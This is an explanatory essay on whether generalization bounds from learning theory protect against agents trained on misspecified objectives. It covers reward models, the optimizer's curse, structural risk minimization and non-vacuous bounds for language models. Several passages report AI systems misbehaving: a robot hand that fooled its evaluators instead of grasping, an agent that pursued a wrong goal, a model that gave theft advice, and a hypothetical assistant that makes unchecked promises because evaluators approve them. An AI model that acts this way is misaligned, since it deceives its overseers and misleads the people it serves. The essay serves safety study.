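# Generalization guarantees for agents with misspecified objectives, and what they imply for safety

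## Agents, objectives and generalization: the background

A generalization guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on the examples it was learned from. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a pattern in a sample also holds in the population it was drawn from. Their textbook use is in prediction tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where every case comes with a correct answer.

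An agent is a system that takes actions. It is often trained using a score for its behaviour, but designers can seldom write a score that captures exactly what they want. The agent may therefore become very good, in both old and new cases, at something slightly different from what they intended. Whether generalization theory offers any protection against this depends on what the theorems measure and on which part of the objective is wrong.

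### An assistant and its reward model

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. For example, suppose a customer tells a customer-service assistant built on a language model that a parcel has not arrived. The assistant can look up the order and report what the record shows, ask for more details, or promise without checking that the parcel will come tomorrow. "Always look up the order first" is a policy, and so is the whole neural network that turns a customer's message into a reply.

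A *reward* is a number that scores a single step or outcome. The company has some reward in mind, the *true objective* r*, though nobody has written it down. Training uses a stand-in, the *proxy objective* r̂. For language-model assistants, the proxy is typically a reward model, a second network that scores replies. In the procedure described in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), people evaluate outputs of a starting model, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and training then adjusts the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The most common type is the Bradley-Terry reward model, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It learns from comparisons between texts. If it gives two replies the scores a and b, it estimates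 the probability that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parcel message looks like this:

| Action | True reward r* | Reward-model score r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order and report the record | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ask for more details | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promise delivery tomorrow without checking | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward model's estimates are nearly right for two of the actions but far too high for the promise, so a policy that maximizes r̂ makes the promise. *Regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen, which here is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the reward model had scored the promise at 0.6, its estimate would still have been off by 0.5, but the assistant would have looked up the order and the regret would have been zero. An objective is *misspecified* when it differs from the true one in a way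 that can change which policy ranks highest.

Most agents act more than once. *Value* is the expected total reward from a state onward under a policy, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the total as r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are successive states. If the promise has a reward of 0.1 today but leads to an angry second message with a reward of −0.5 tomorrow, its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. If looking up the order has a reward of 0.8 and settles the matter, the regret from making the promise grows from 0.7 to 1.15.

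Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best outcome, not how much harm it does. Asking for more details has a regret of 0.3 but may still leave the customer better off than having no assistant. Marklund and colleagues raise this objection to much of the theory and propose comparing against the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent.

### Samples, distributions and risk

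The developers now want to know how often the assistant errs. They collect m customer messages x₁, …, xₘ and label each with the right action, yᵢ. We model these pairs as draws from a *distribution* P, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of message and label. The draws are *independent* if knowing some of them does not help to predict the others. A thousand messages from a thousand different customers are nearly independent. If ten customers with the same few complaints sent all thousand, the messages would contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

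Let the loss ℓ be 1 when the policy's action differs from the label and 0 when the two agree. The *empirical risk* is the average loss on the sample:

R̂(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(π(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *generalization risk* is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution:

R(π) = E[ℓ(π(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

If the assistant gets 40 of 1,000 messages wrong, R̂ is 0.04. We can't compute R directly, because that would require knowing all of P. If we fixed the policy before collecting the sample, the standard error is about 0.006, so R is probably between 0.028 and 0.052. Training complicates this because it uses the sample to select the policy. A *generalization bound* covers that case by guaranteeing that, with high probability over the sample, R(π) exceeds R̂(π) by at most a stated amount. The bound is *vacuous* if it only limits the error rate to, say, 1.3.

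Both kinds of risk measure disagreement with the labels. If the label for the parcel message marks the unchecked promise as right, making that promise adds nothing to either risk. Both are also defined on the same distribution P, but next year's messages may follow a different one, partly because of what the assistant has told customers in the meantime.

### Three ways for an objective to be wrong

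The phrase "wrong objective" can refer to the source of the labels or reward, the class of functions available during training, or what the agent learned from a correct reward.

People who supply labels may report something other than the true objective, even when they are careful. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which human evaluators watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the evaluators could not tell this from grasping. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Evaluators who see only the parcel assistant's replies cannot know whether it opened the order record, and a firm promise makes a good impression. The reward model's score of 0.9 may then accurately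 predict their approval.

A different error arises when the true objective r* lies outside F, the set of functions from which training picks r̂. Even unlimited, error-free data will then lead only to the best member of F, which still differs from r*. A standard reward model gives each reply one score that applies to everyone, yet Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of only 63% to 77% in studies that compared annotators with one another or with researchers. If 60% of customers prefer short answers and 40% prefer full ones, a single score has to rank one style first for all of them. No scores can represent circular preferences, because a person who prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Lecture 8*, from the material that accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists such preferences among the reasons to doubt that one number can represent what people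 want, along with preferences that drift during labelling or change with the framing of the question.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct in every training case, but the agent learns a different goal that agrees with it in those cases. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels of the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end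 of the level.

The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that reran the experiment, found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, this difference could plausibly be due only to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

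It is also unclear whether the agent has an internal goal. One part of Langosco and colleagues' network chose the actions and another estimated value. The value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the value estimate peaked just before it. The two parts had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports evidence that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines the failure by behaviour. The system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but in the new setting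 its behaviour fits some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Average reward gives only a weak signal for this fix, because a policy that misses every moved coin loses at most 0.2 of 10 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the general point that a policy with the wrong goal is close to optimal on average when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare in training. In that paper's experiments, training methods that aim to minimize the worst regret over all environments led to misgeneralization less often, but did not eliminate it.

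This is consistent with a generalization bound. On new levels with the coin in its usual place, the original agent does well, so its empirical risk and its generalization risk are both low. It fails on a different distribution. An agent's competence can make such a failure worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they paired it with a guide that visited them in a wrong order, it kept following, was penalized repeatedly and scored far lower than a policy that moved at random.

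Langosco and colleagues note that the training reward helps distinguish these cases. Unintended behaviour that scores well on it, such as the unchecked promise (0.9), suggests a faulty reward, while competent behaviour that scores badly, such as running past the coin (zero), suggests misgeneralization. With real assistants, the cause can remain unclear. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have misgeneralized because its training contained few harmful questions and "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the others. But the labellers were instructed to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers.

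Researchers also define "misspecified" differently. Shah and colleagues call feedback misspecified when it is incorrect and underspecified when it fits several goals, and they attribute misgeneralization to underspecified feedback. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count under-specified goals as misspecified.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of value can mislead even when the objective is right and no estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if a decision maker always picks the option with the highest estimate, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate.

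For example, two candidate replies might both have a true value of 0.6, with each independently estimated at 0.7 or 0.5 with equal probability. At least one estimate is 0.7 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65. Selecting the reply with the higher estimate is therefore enough to overstate its value by 0.05 on average. If the two estimates always erred together, the higher estimate would average 0.6.

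More options make the effect larger. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The overestimate averages 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate among ten replies averages about 0.75, but the true value of that reply is still 0.6.

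To prove this, let i be the option with the highest estimate and k the one with the highest true value. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for k, and the true value of i is at most the true value of k, so the overestimate for i is at least as large as the overestimate for k. Since k does not depend on the noise and the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for k averages zero, so the overestimate for i averages at least zero.

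Overestimation need not cause regret. If all the replies are equally good, any choice has zero regret, even if its value was overestimated. Regret appears when the options differ and noise in the estimates changes their ranking. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The average overestimate in this case is 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had given 0.22.

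Choosing a policy by its empirical risk is the same operation. The policy with the fewest errors on the sample leads partly by luck, so its empirical risk tends to understate its generalization risk. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers several models that share one validation set and notes that the expected inflation from picking the best is never negative. The simplest generalization bounds allow for this with a margin that grows with the number of policies considered. A 2015 proposal tried to turn this feature into a safety method. Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities.

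Both remedies address random error in the estimates. Another thousand labels from the same evaluators would confirm the score of 0.9 for the unchecked promise, because that score does not come from sampling error. Suppose that one message in ten concerns a late parcel and that the evaluators approve the promise every time. A policy that agrees with every label has an empirical risk of zero, and with a large enough sample a bound could put its generalization risk below 1%. The company would still object to what the policy does in 10% of cases. A bound limits the gap between the risk on the sample and the risk on the distribution, which leaves open what it can establish about an agent when the sample measures the wrong quantity.

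## What a generalization bound proves, and the proposal to use one for safety

The simplest generalization bound covers a finite list of n policies. Its proof starts with a single policy chosen without looking at the sample, then extends the result to all n policies at once, so that it also covers whichever one training picks.

### The bound for a finite list of policies

Suppose we fix a policy π before collecting any data. Its losses on the m labelled cases are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value R(π), and the empirical risk R̂(π) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such an average lands far from its expectation. For any margin ε,

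P(|R(π) − R̂(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

The proof follows a strategy that Seldin (2025) uses for a family of such inequalities in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Let S be the sum of the m differences between R(π) and the observed losses. For any λ > 0, S reaches mε exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λmε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t, so S reaches mε with probability at most E[e^(λS)] / e^(λmε). The cases are independent, so E[e^(λS)] is a product of m factors, and each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because the loss is between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(mλ²/8 − λmε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). Including deviations in the other direction doubles this bound.

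With 10,000 cases and a 1% chance of failure, the margin is √(log 200 / 20,000), or 1.6 percentage points. (All logarithms here are natural.)

This result does not apply to a policy chosen by training on the same sample. Seldin gives the example of a rule that uses a student's ID to predict whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are 2,000 students, the sample consists of 1,000 random draws, and the class of rules contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the IDs. At least one rule will then fit the sample perfectly. But the sample includes at most half of the students, and the rule's predictions for the others are no better than chance, so its expected error rate is at least 25%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that rule would wrongly put its error rate at about 5% or less.

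The repair is the *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Call a sample misleading for a policy if R̂ and R differ by ε or more. For each policy this has a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²), so the probability that the sample misleads for at least one of the n policies is at most 2n·e^(−2mε²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we get the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list satisfies

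R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √((log n + log(2/δ)) / 2m)

The inequality holds for all n policies at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects, regardless of the method. For the birthday rules, n is 2^2000 and the margin is 83 percentage points. Random guessing is wrong only half the time, so the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee for these rules.

If n = 2^100 (about 10^30 policies), δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, then log n is 69.3, log(2/δ) is 5.3, and the margin is √(74.6 / 20,000) = 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. The margin grows slowly with the number of policies, and squaring n to 2^200 raises it only to 8.5 points. However, a margin one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many cases. For a margin of 0.1 points, the developers would need 74.6 / (2 × 0.001²), or about 37 million labelled cases.

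That figure falls sharply if the selected policy makes no mistakes on the sample. A policy with a true error rate above 0.1% gets m cases right in a row with probability below e^(−0.001m). Summed over 2^100 policies, this probability drops below 1% once m reaches about 74,000. Bernstein's inequality, which Seldin also proves, covers intermediate cases by taking the variance of the loss into account. When that variance is close to zero, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

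The bound also limits how far the selected policy falls short of the best one on the list. Suppose training picks the policy with the lowest empirical risk. Its true risk is at most ε above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best policy's, which is at most ε above the best policy's true risk. The selected policy's true risk is therefore within 2ε of the best policy's, or about 12 points in the example. This gap counts disagreements with the labels and compares the selected policy only with others on the list, so the result bounds regret only in that limited sense.

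The 99% describes the procedure of drawing a sample and selecting a policy. Sterkenburg cautions in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that it does not follow that there is a 99% probability of low true risk for the particular policy whose low error rate the developers have just observed. That conclusion requires a further argument, for instance that a developer who always acts on such bounds will rarely go wrong.

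### Infinite classes

A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so log n is infinite. But on a sample of m cases with two possible actions each, the class can produce at most 2^m patterns of choices. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded this part of the theory, applied the union bound to those patterns.

The *VC dimension* d of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern. If d is finite, the number of patterns on m cases grows roughly like m^d, so d log m replaces log n. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the margin for linear classifiers as √((8/m)(d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ))), where d is the number of input features plus one. For nine features, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the margin is 27 points, more than four times the margin for the list of 2^100 policies.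 The paper describes this formula as intentionally conservative in small samples.

VC dimension doesn't always increase with the number of parameters. Sterkenburg gives the example of a class of sine functions whose only adjustable parameter is the frequency. This class can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. He also reports the theory's central theorem, which says that the empirical risks of all members of a class approach their true risks together, at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution, exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite.

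*Rademacher complexity* measures how well, on average, the class can match random labels on a sample. If a class fits random labels well, its complexity is high, and a good fit to real labels is weak evidence that it will generalize. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a forum post about teaching moral concepts to AI systems, describes Rademacher complexity as a generalization of VC dimension. Bounds of this kind can be correct but uninformative. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that they may be numerically loose for models that fit all their training data.

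### A limit on search as a safety method

The margin grows with n, so a designer can tighten the bound by considering fewer policies. *Structural Risk Minimization*, a 2015 post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, proposed using this to make an agent safe even if its utility function isn't quite what its designers want. A utility function is the formal measure of how good an outcome is.

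The post starts with the optimizer's curse. Designers who can't measure what they want have to maximize a proxy that correlates with it, and maximizing the proxy hard enough tends to find cases where the correlation fails. Overfitting is the machine learning version of this problem. Fit to existing data correlates with fit to future data, but optimizing the first too far makes the second worse. Practitioners respond with *regularization*, which constrains the optimization, for example by stopping it early. The post discusses whether the theory behind these constraints could help make badly specified value functions safer.

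The post applies the theory to a hypothetical learner that receives m moral classifications, which are thought experiments paired with the correct decision. A thought experiment might be a sequence of sensor readings followed by two possible motor commands, and the policy chooses between them by outputting one bit. P is now a distribution over moral problems, and the finite-class bound limits how often the policy decides wrongly on new problems.

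The post concedes that this bound is poor if the class is large enough to be useful. It therefore turns to *structural risk minimization*, another method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which works with a sequence of growing classes C₁ ⊂ C₂ ⊂ C₃ and so on, where Cᵢ contains nᵢ policies. Each policy receives the score

R̂(π) + √((log nᵢ + log(2/δ)) / 2m)

where Cᵢ is the smallest class that contains it, and the method selects the policy with the lowest score. The post suggests listing all computer programs in order, which we can take to mean shorter ones first, and letting Cᵢ be the first i programs. A program far down the list then carries a larger penalty and has to make up for it with a better fit.

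Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short program at position 2^100 disagrees with 14% of the labels and a long one at position 2^1000 disagrees with only 4%. With δ = 0.01, their scores are:

| Labelled cases | Short program | Long program | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 + 6.1 = 20.1% | 4 + 18.7 = 22.7% | Short |
| 1,000,000 | 14 + 0.6 = 14.6% | 4 + 1.9 = 5.9% | Long |

The switch comes at about 16,000 cases. Minimizing empirical risk alone would select the long program in both rows. The post describes its method as a soft version of early stopping and a form of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. The learner optimizes less hard when it knows less about the utility function.

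As the post states it, the score lacks a term. The finite-class bound applies to a single class fixed in advance, but here the data also determine the class. Under the post's penalty, the probability that the sample misleads for the program at position j is at most δ/j. The union bound adds these probabilities over all programs, and it fails because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With δ = 0.01, the first 2^100 programs bring the total to 0.70. Past about 2^143 programs it exceeds 1, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

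Sterkenburg gives the standard remedy. The designer chooses weights w(i) that add up to at most 1 and allows class Cᵢ only the share w(i)δ of the total failure probability. This adds log(1/w(i)) under the square root:

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √((log nᵢ + log(1/w(i)) + log(2/δ)) / 2m)

The designer has to set the weights before seeing the sample because, as Seldin stresses, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply if the permitted failure probability depends on the data. The size of the extra term depends on the sequence of classes. If each class adds one program and w(i) = 1/(i(i+1)), the term is about 139 at position 2^100, and the margin at 10,000 cases rises from 6.1 to 10.3 points. If each class is twice as large as the one before, the class with 2^100 programs is only the hundredth, the term is log(100 × 101) = 9.2, and the margin is 6.5 points. The omission is therefore easy to repair. PAC-Bayes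 bounds extend the same weighting to policies drawn at random from a learned distribution.

### What the penalty rewards

The theorem holds for any ordering of programs chosen before seeing the data. If a program is near the front, its empirical risk is therefore a more reliable guide to its true risk, but its position has no bearing on how much harm it would do. Sterkenburg likewise defends the preference for simple classes on the grounds that the guarantee requires a limited class, whether or not the truth is simple.

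A preference for simplicity can be a disadvantage for safety. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that when developers try to align a powerful model with complex human values, many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives. The CoinRun agent is a plausible small example, since "run to the right" is arguably a shorter program than "find the coin".

If the class contains no good policy, a narrow search will not find one. Sterkenburg splits the true risk of the selected policy into the risk of the best policy in the class, called the *approximation error*, and the excess over it, called the *estimation error*. The bound controls the estimation error. A commenter on *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* suspected that in such schemes the choice of class is "doing a huge amount of the work". However, if a developer sees that even the selected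 policy disagrees with many labels, they learn that the class is inadequate.

Developers can also get a guarantee without limiting the search. Sterkenburg notes that practitioners normally check the selected rule on an independent test set. Those test cases played no part in selecting the rule, so it counts as a single fixed policy, and 10,000 fresh labels give a margin of 1.6 points no matter how many policies training considered. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* adds that this formula isn't automatically valid on the data that training used. The test set gives this margin for only one use. If developers compare many candidates on it and keep the best, they are again selecting from a finite class, and the log n term returns to the bound. Structural risk minimization still has one advantage over a test-set check, because it affects which policy the developers get.

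### Overfitting and a wrong objective

The analogy between overfitting and optimizing a proxy is sound for selection among noisy estimates. With m labels, the empirical risk of a fixed policy has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m). In the optimizer's curse calculation, the largest of n normally distributed errors, one per policy, averages at most σ√(2 log n), where σ is their standard deviation. Substituting 1/(2√m) for σ gives √(log n / (2m)), the main term of the finite-class bound. Considering fewer policies or collecting more labels reduces this kind of error.

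But a proxy can differ from the true objective for other reasons. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on alignment, describes how a powerful agent that maximizes a proxy U instead of the true values V will in effect seek out the places where U is higher than V. This happens whether the difference comes from sampling noise or a mistake in U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats estimation error and misspecification as separate sources of the gap between what developers intend and what a model learns to pursue. The finite-class bound has a term for estimation error but none for misspecification.

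Suppose the two programs in the table are policies for the parcel assistant, which now only chooses between looking up the order and replying at once. As before, a tenth of the messages are about late parcels, and the evaluators approve every unchecked promise. The short program looks up the order for every late parcel, so it disagrees with the labels on all of those messages, and it also errs on other messages that make up 4% of the total. The long program has learned when the evaluators like a promise, so it matches their labels on late parcels and errs only on other messages, again 4% of the total. Judged by what the company wants, the short program is wrong on 4% of messages and the long one on 14%.

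The scores in the table stay the same, but the method selects the better program with 10,000 labels and the worse one with a million. The penalty shrinks as labels accumulate, whether or not they are right, so the method treats many mistaken labels as good knowledge of the objective. Even at 10,000 labels, it selects the better program only because that program happens to be shorter. If the promise-making program had come first in the order, the method would have selected it at any sample size.

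In general, let η be the share of cases in which the label differs from the right action. A policy's true error rate, R*(π), is then at most R(π) + η. Combined with the finite-class bound, this gives

R*(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √((log n + log(2/δ)) / 2m) + η

More data shrinks the square-root term but does not change η. In the example, η is 0.1, and the long program has 4% disagreement and a true error rate of 14%, which is exactly the limit.

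Random labelling errors are less harmful. If there are two actions and the evaluators pick the wrong one at random in 10% of cases, regardless of the message, then R(π) = 0.1 + 0.8R*(π). The policy with the lowest R still has the lowest R*, and more labels help to find it. The analogy with overfitting fails when the errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

If we read the post as assuming correct decisions in every thought experiment, η is zero and the conclusion is valid. But the agent then has a finite sample of a correct objective rather than a misspecified one, which is a narrower problem than the safety of an agent whose utility function isn't quite what its designers want.

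### Problems unlike the training cases

The post lists as a limitation its assumption that the same fixed distribution P generates the training problems and defines the risk on future ones. It says this assumption "does not really make sense". Seldin says his bounds are invalid unless this assumption holds and the sample is independent and identically distributed. His example of a change in distribution is a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to handle tweets. An agent trained on thought experiments faces a bigger change, since it will act in situations that nobody wrote down for it.

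*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* reaches the same conclusion about moral concepts and considers online and active learning as alternatives. It also raises a problem that arises even before the distribution changes. If people label written descriptions of moral decisions, the agent has to turn its own model of the world into such a description before it can apply what it learned, and humans may not be able to understand that model.

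The second limitation described in the post is that learning stops once the learner has received its examples and selected a policy. It could keep learning from its environment only if that policy were itself a program that could learn, and according to the post, finding one would probably take far too many training examples. The finite-class bound gives an idea of the scale. If such a program took up one megabyte, or 8 million bits, log n would be about 5.5 million, and a margin of ten points would require about 277 million labelled thought experiments.

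A commenter on the post suggested a way to deal with the first limitation. The system would receive labelled problems from a training distribution and then observe new problems, without their answers, from a possibly different one. A statistical test would check whether the two distributions are the same. If it detected a difference, the system would alert a human and ask for labels on the new problems. Otherwise, the commenter thought, the distributions could not be very different and the old guarantee should mostly still apply. The designer could set the false alarm rate low. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics.

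The idea is reasonable for average error. If no event's probability differs by more than t between the two distributions, then no policy's error rate differs by more than t, as long as the right answer to each problem stays the same. A test that finds no difference gives some evidence that t is small, but how small depends on the number of new problems. Suppose that 0.1% of the new messages belong to a type that never occurred in training. A batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and then no test could detect the change. The undetected messages can raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. That hardly matters if the loss counts every mistake as 1, but it may matter a great deal if those messages are the ones where a wrong action can't be undone.

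A test that uses only the problems, and not their right answers, cannot detect some changes. If the delivery company changes its refund rules, customers may write the same messages as before even though the right answers are now different, and the test will pass. The test also needs a batch of new problems before it can produce a result. Until the batch is complete, the agent must either wait or act on those problems with no assurance that the old guarantee covers them.

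## Bounds computed for current language models, and what they certify

The finite-class bound depends on how many policies training could have selected. The language model Qwen3.5-4B has about 4 billion parameters, which take up about 64 billion bits at 16 bits each, so its class contains up to 2^(64 billion) policies. With 450,000 labelled cases, the margin would be about 22,000 percentage points. Reducing it to ten points would require 2.2 trillion cases.

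Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity have a similar problem. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that they are vacuous for neural networks, which are often flexible enough to fit random labels. These bounds treat all parameter settings alike, so they have to allow for the ones that generalize poorly.

### Paying only for the policy selected

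*PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid this by treating policies unequally. They reuse the weights from the repaired version of structural risk minimization, but with a separate weight P(h) for each policy h, which gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

In the general theory, training returns a probability distribution over policies, and the margin depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of this distribution from the weights P. If the distribution puts all its probability on a single policy h, the divergence is log(1/P(h)).

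Lotfi and colleagues base the weights on compression. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct a policy h, its weight P(h) is about 2^(−C), and log(1/P(h)) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. The second term accounts for marking where the file ends. Training may search every possible parameter setting, because the bound's complexity term depends only on the file length for the policy that training returns.

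With this method, Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters, but they had to train heavily compressed models from scratch. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), models with such bounds wrote low-quality text, so it was unclear what the bounds implied for better models. That paper extended non-vacuous bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting individual tokens (words or parts of words) as data points instead of whole documents. Both sets of bounds cover errors in predicting existing text, not the text an agent produces.

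### A bound for training with a verifier

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) computes bounds for models trained on scores for their own output. A program called a *verifier* checks each output, for instance by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests, and usually scores it 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. The policy h is a base model plus an update to its weights. Since the base model is fixed in advance, C counts only the bits of the update.

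The randomness of text generation complicates the proof. At each step, the model gives every token a number ℓ and picks a token with probability proportional to e^ℓ. Two policies may therefore write different texts in response to the same prompt, but the union bound needs one sample that applies to all policies. Zhu and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max trick*, which adds independent random noise to each ℓ and picks the token with the largest sum. Each noise value has the form −log E, where E follows the standard exponential distribution, so the chosen token is the one with the smallest E·e^(−ℓ). These products behave like waiting times for events that occur at rates e^ℓ. The chance that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the probability the model originally assigned to that token. The whole reply is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise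 and h, and the noise has the same distribution for every policy, so one sample of prompts and noise applies to all of them.

Let s(h) be the expected score of policy h on a new prompt, and ŝ(h) its average score over m prompts with n replies each. For scores between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

s(h) ≥ ŝ(h) − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / 2m)

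The proof splits the error into two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from the random replies to them. Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each part, with a failure probability of δP(h)/2. The first part involves m independent prompts and the second involves mn independent replies, so the second margin is smaller by a factor of √n.

As an illustration, take 450,000 prompts, 64 replies to each and δ = 0.05. The penalties for updates of different sizes are:

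| Size of update | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4,000 bits | 6.3 points |
| 1 million bits | 99 points |
| 10 million bits | 312 points |

The last bound is vacuous, although 10 million bits is only 1.25 megabytes. The number of prompts matters as much as the number of bits. With 10,000 prompts instead of 450,000, the 4,000-bit update would add 42 points to the bound.

The theorem also covers agents that act over several turns, provided their environment is deterministic or its randomness can be written as noise that does not depend on the policy. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change over time, such as live online tools.

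### How the updates became so small

Zhu and colleagues first trained a large update, the *teacher*, and then used it to train a much smaller one, the *student*. The bound penalizes only the student's complexity. The teacher used LoRA, a common method that trains a pair of small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. The student had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. Fixed random matrices converted these numbers into changes to the weights. During the student's training, it wrote answers and the teacher supplied a target for every token. Finally, Zhu and colleagues rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels.

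The resulting updates took up less than one kilobyte each. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

All the main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B as the base model. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured the average score on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty at 95% confidence. The total penalties in the table follow from their formula:

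| Domain | Prompts | Size of update (bits) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy but still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. This is substantial because a model that had only memorized its training answers could not have both such a short update and such a high score on so many prompts.

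Simpler procedures did much worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly with the verifier, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. The smallest standard LoRA update to the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. A model half the size with a standard LoRA update got a bound slightly above random guessing but below the accuracy of its base model. The certificate applies only to the student, so a developer who deploys the more accurate teacher has no certificate for it. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown such small updates can preserve performance in much larger models.

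### What the certificate covers

The theorem certifies the average score that the verifier gives on new prompts from the training distribution. A developer can't use it to conclude how the model will score on a particular prompt, whether the verifier's scores are correct, or how the model will perform on prompts from a different distribution.

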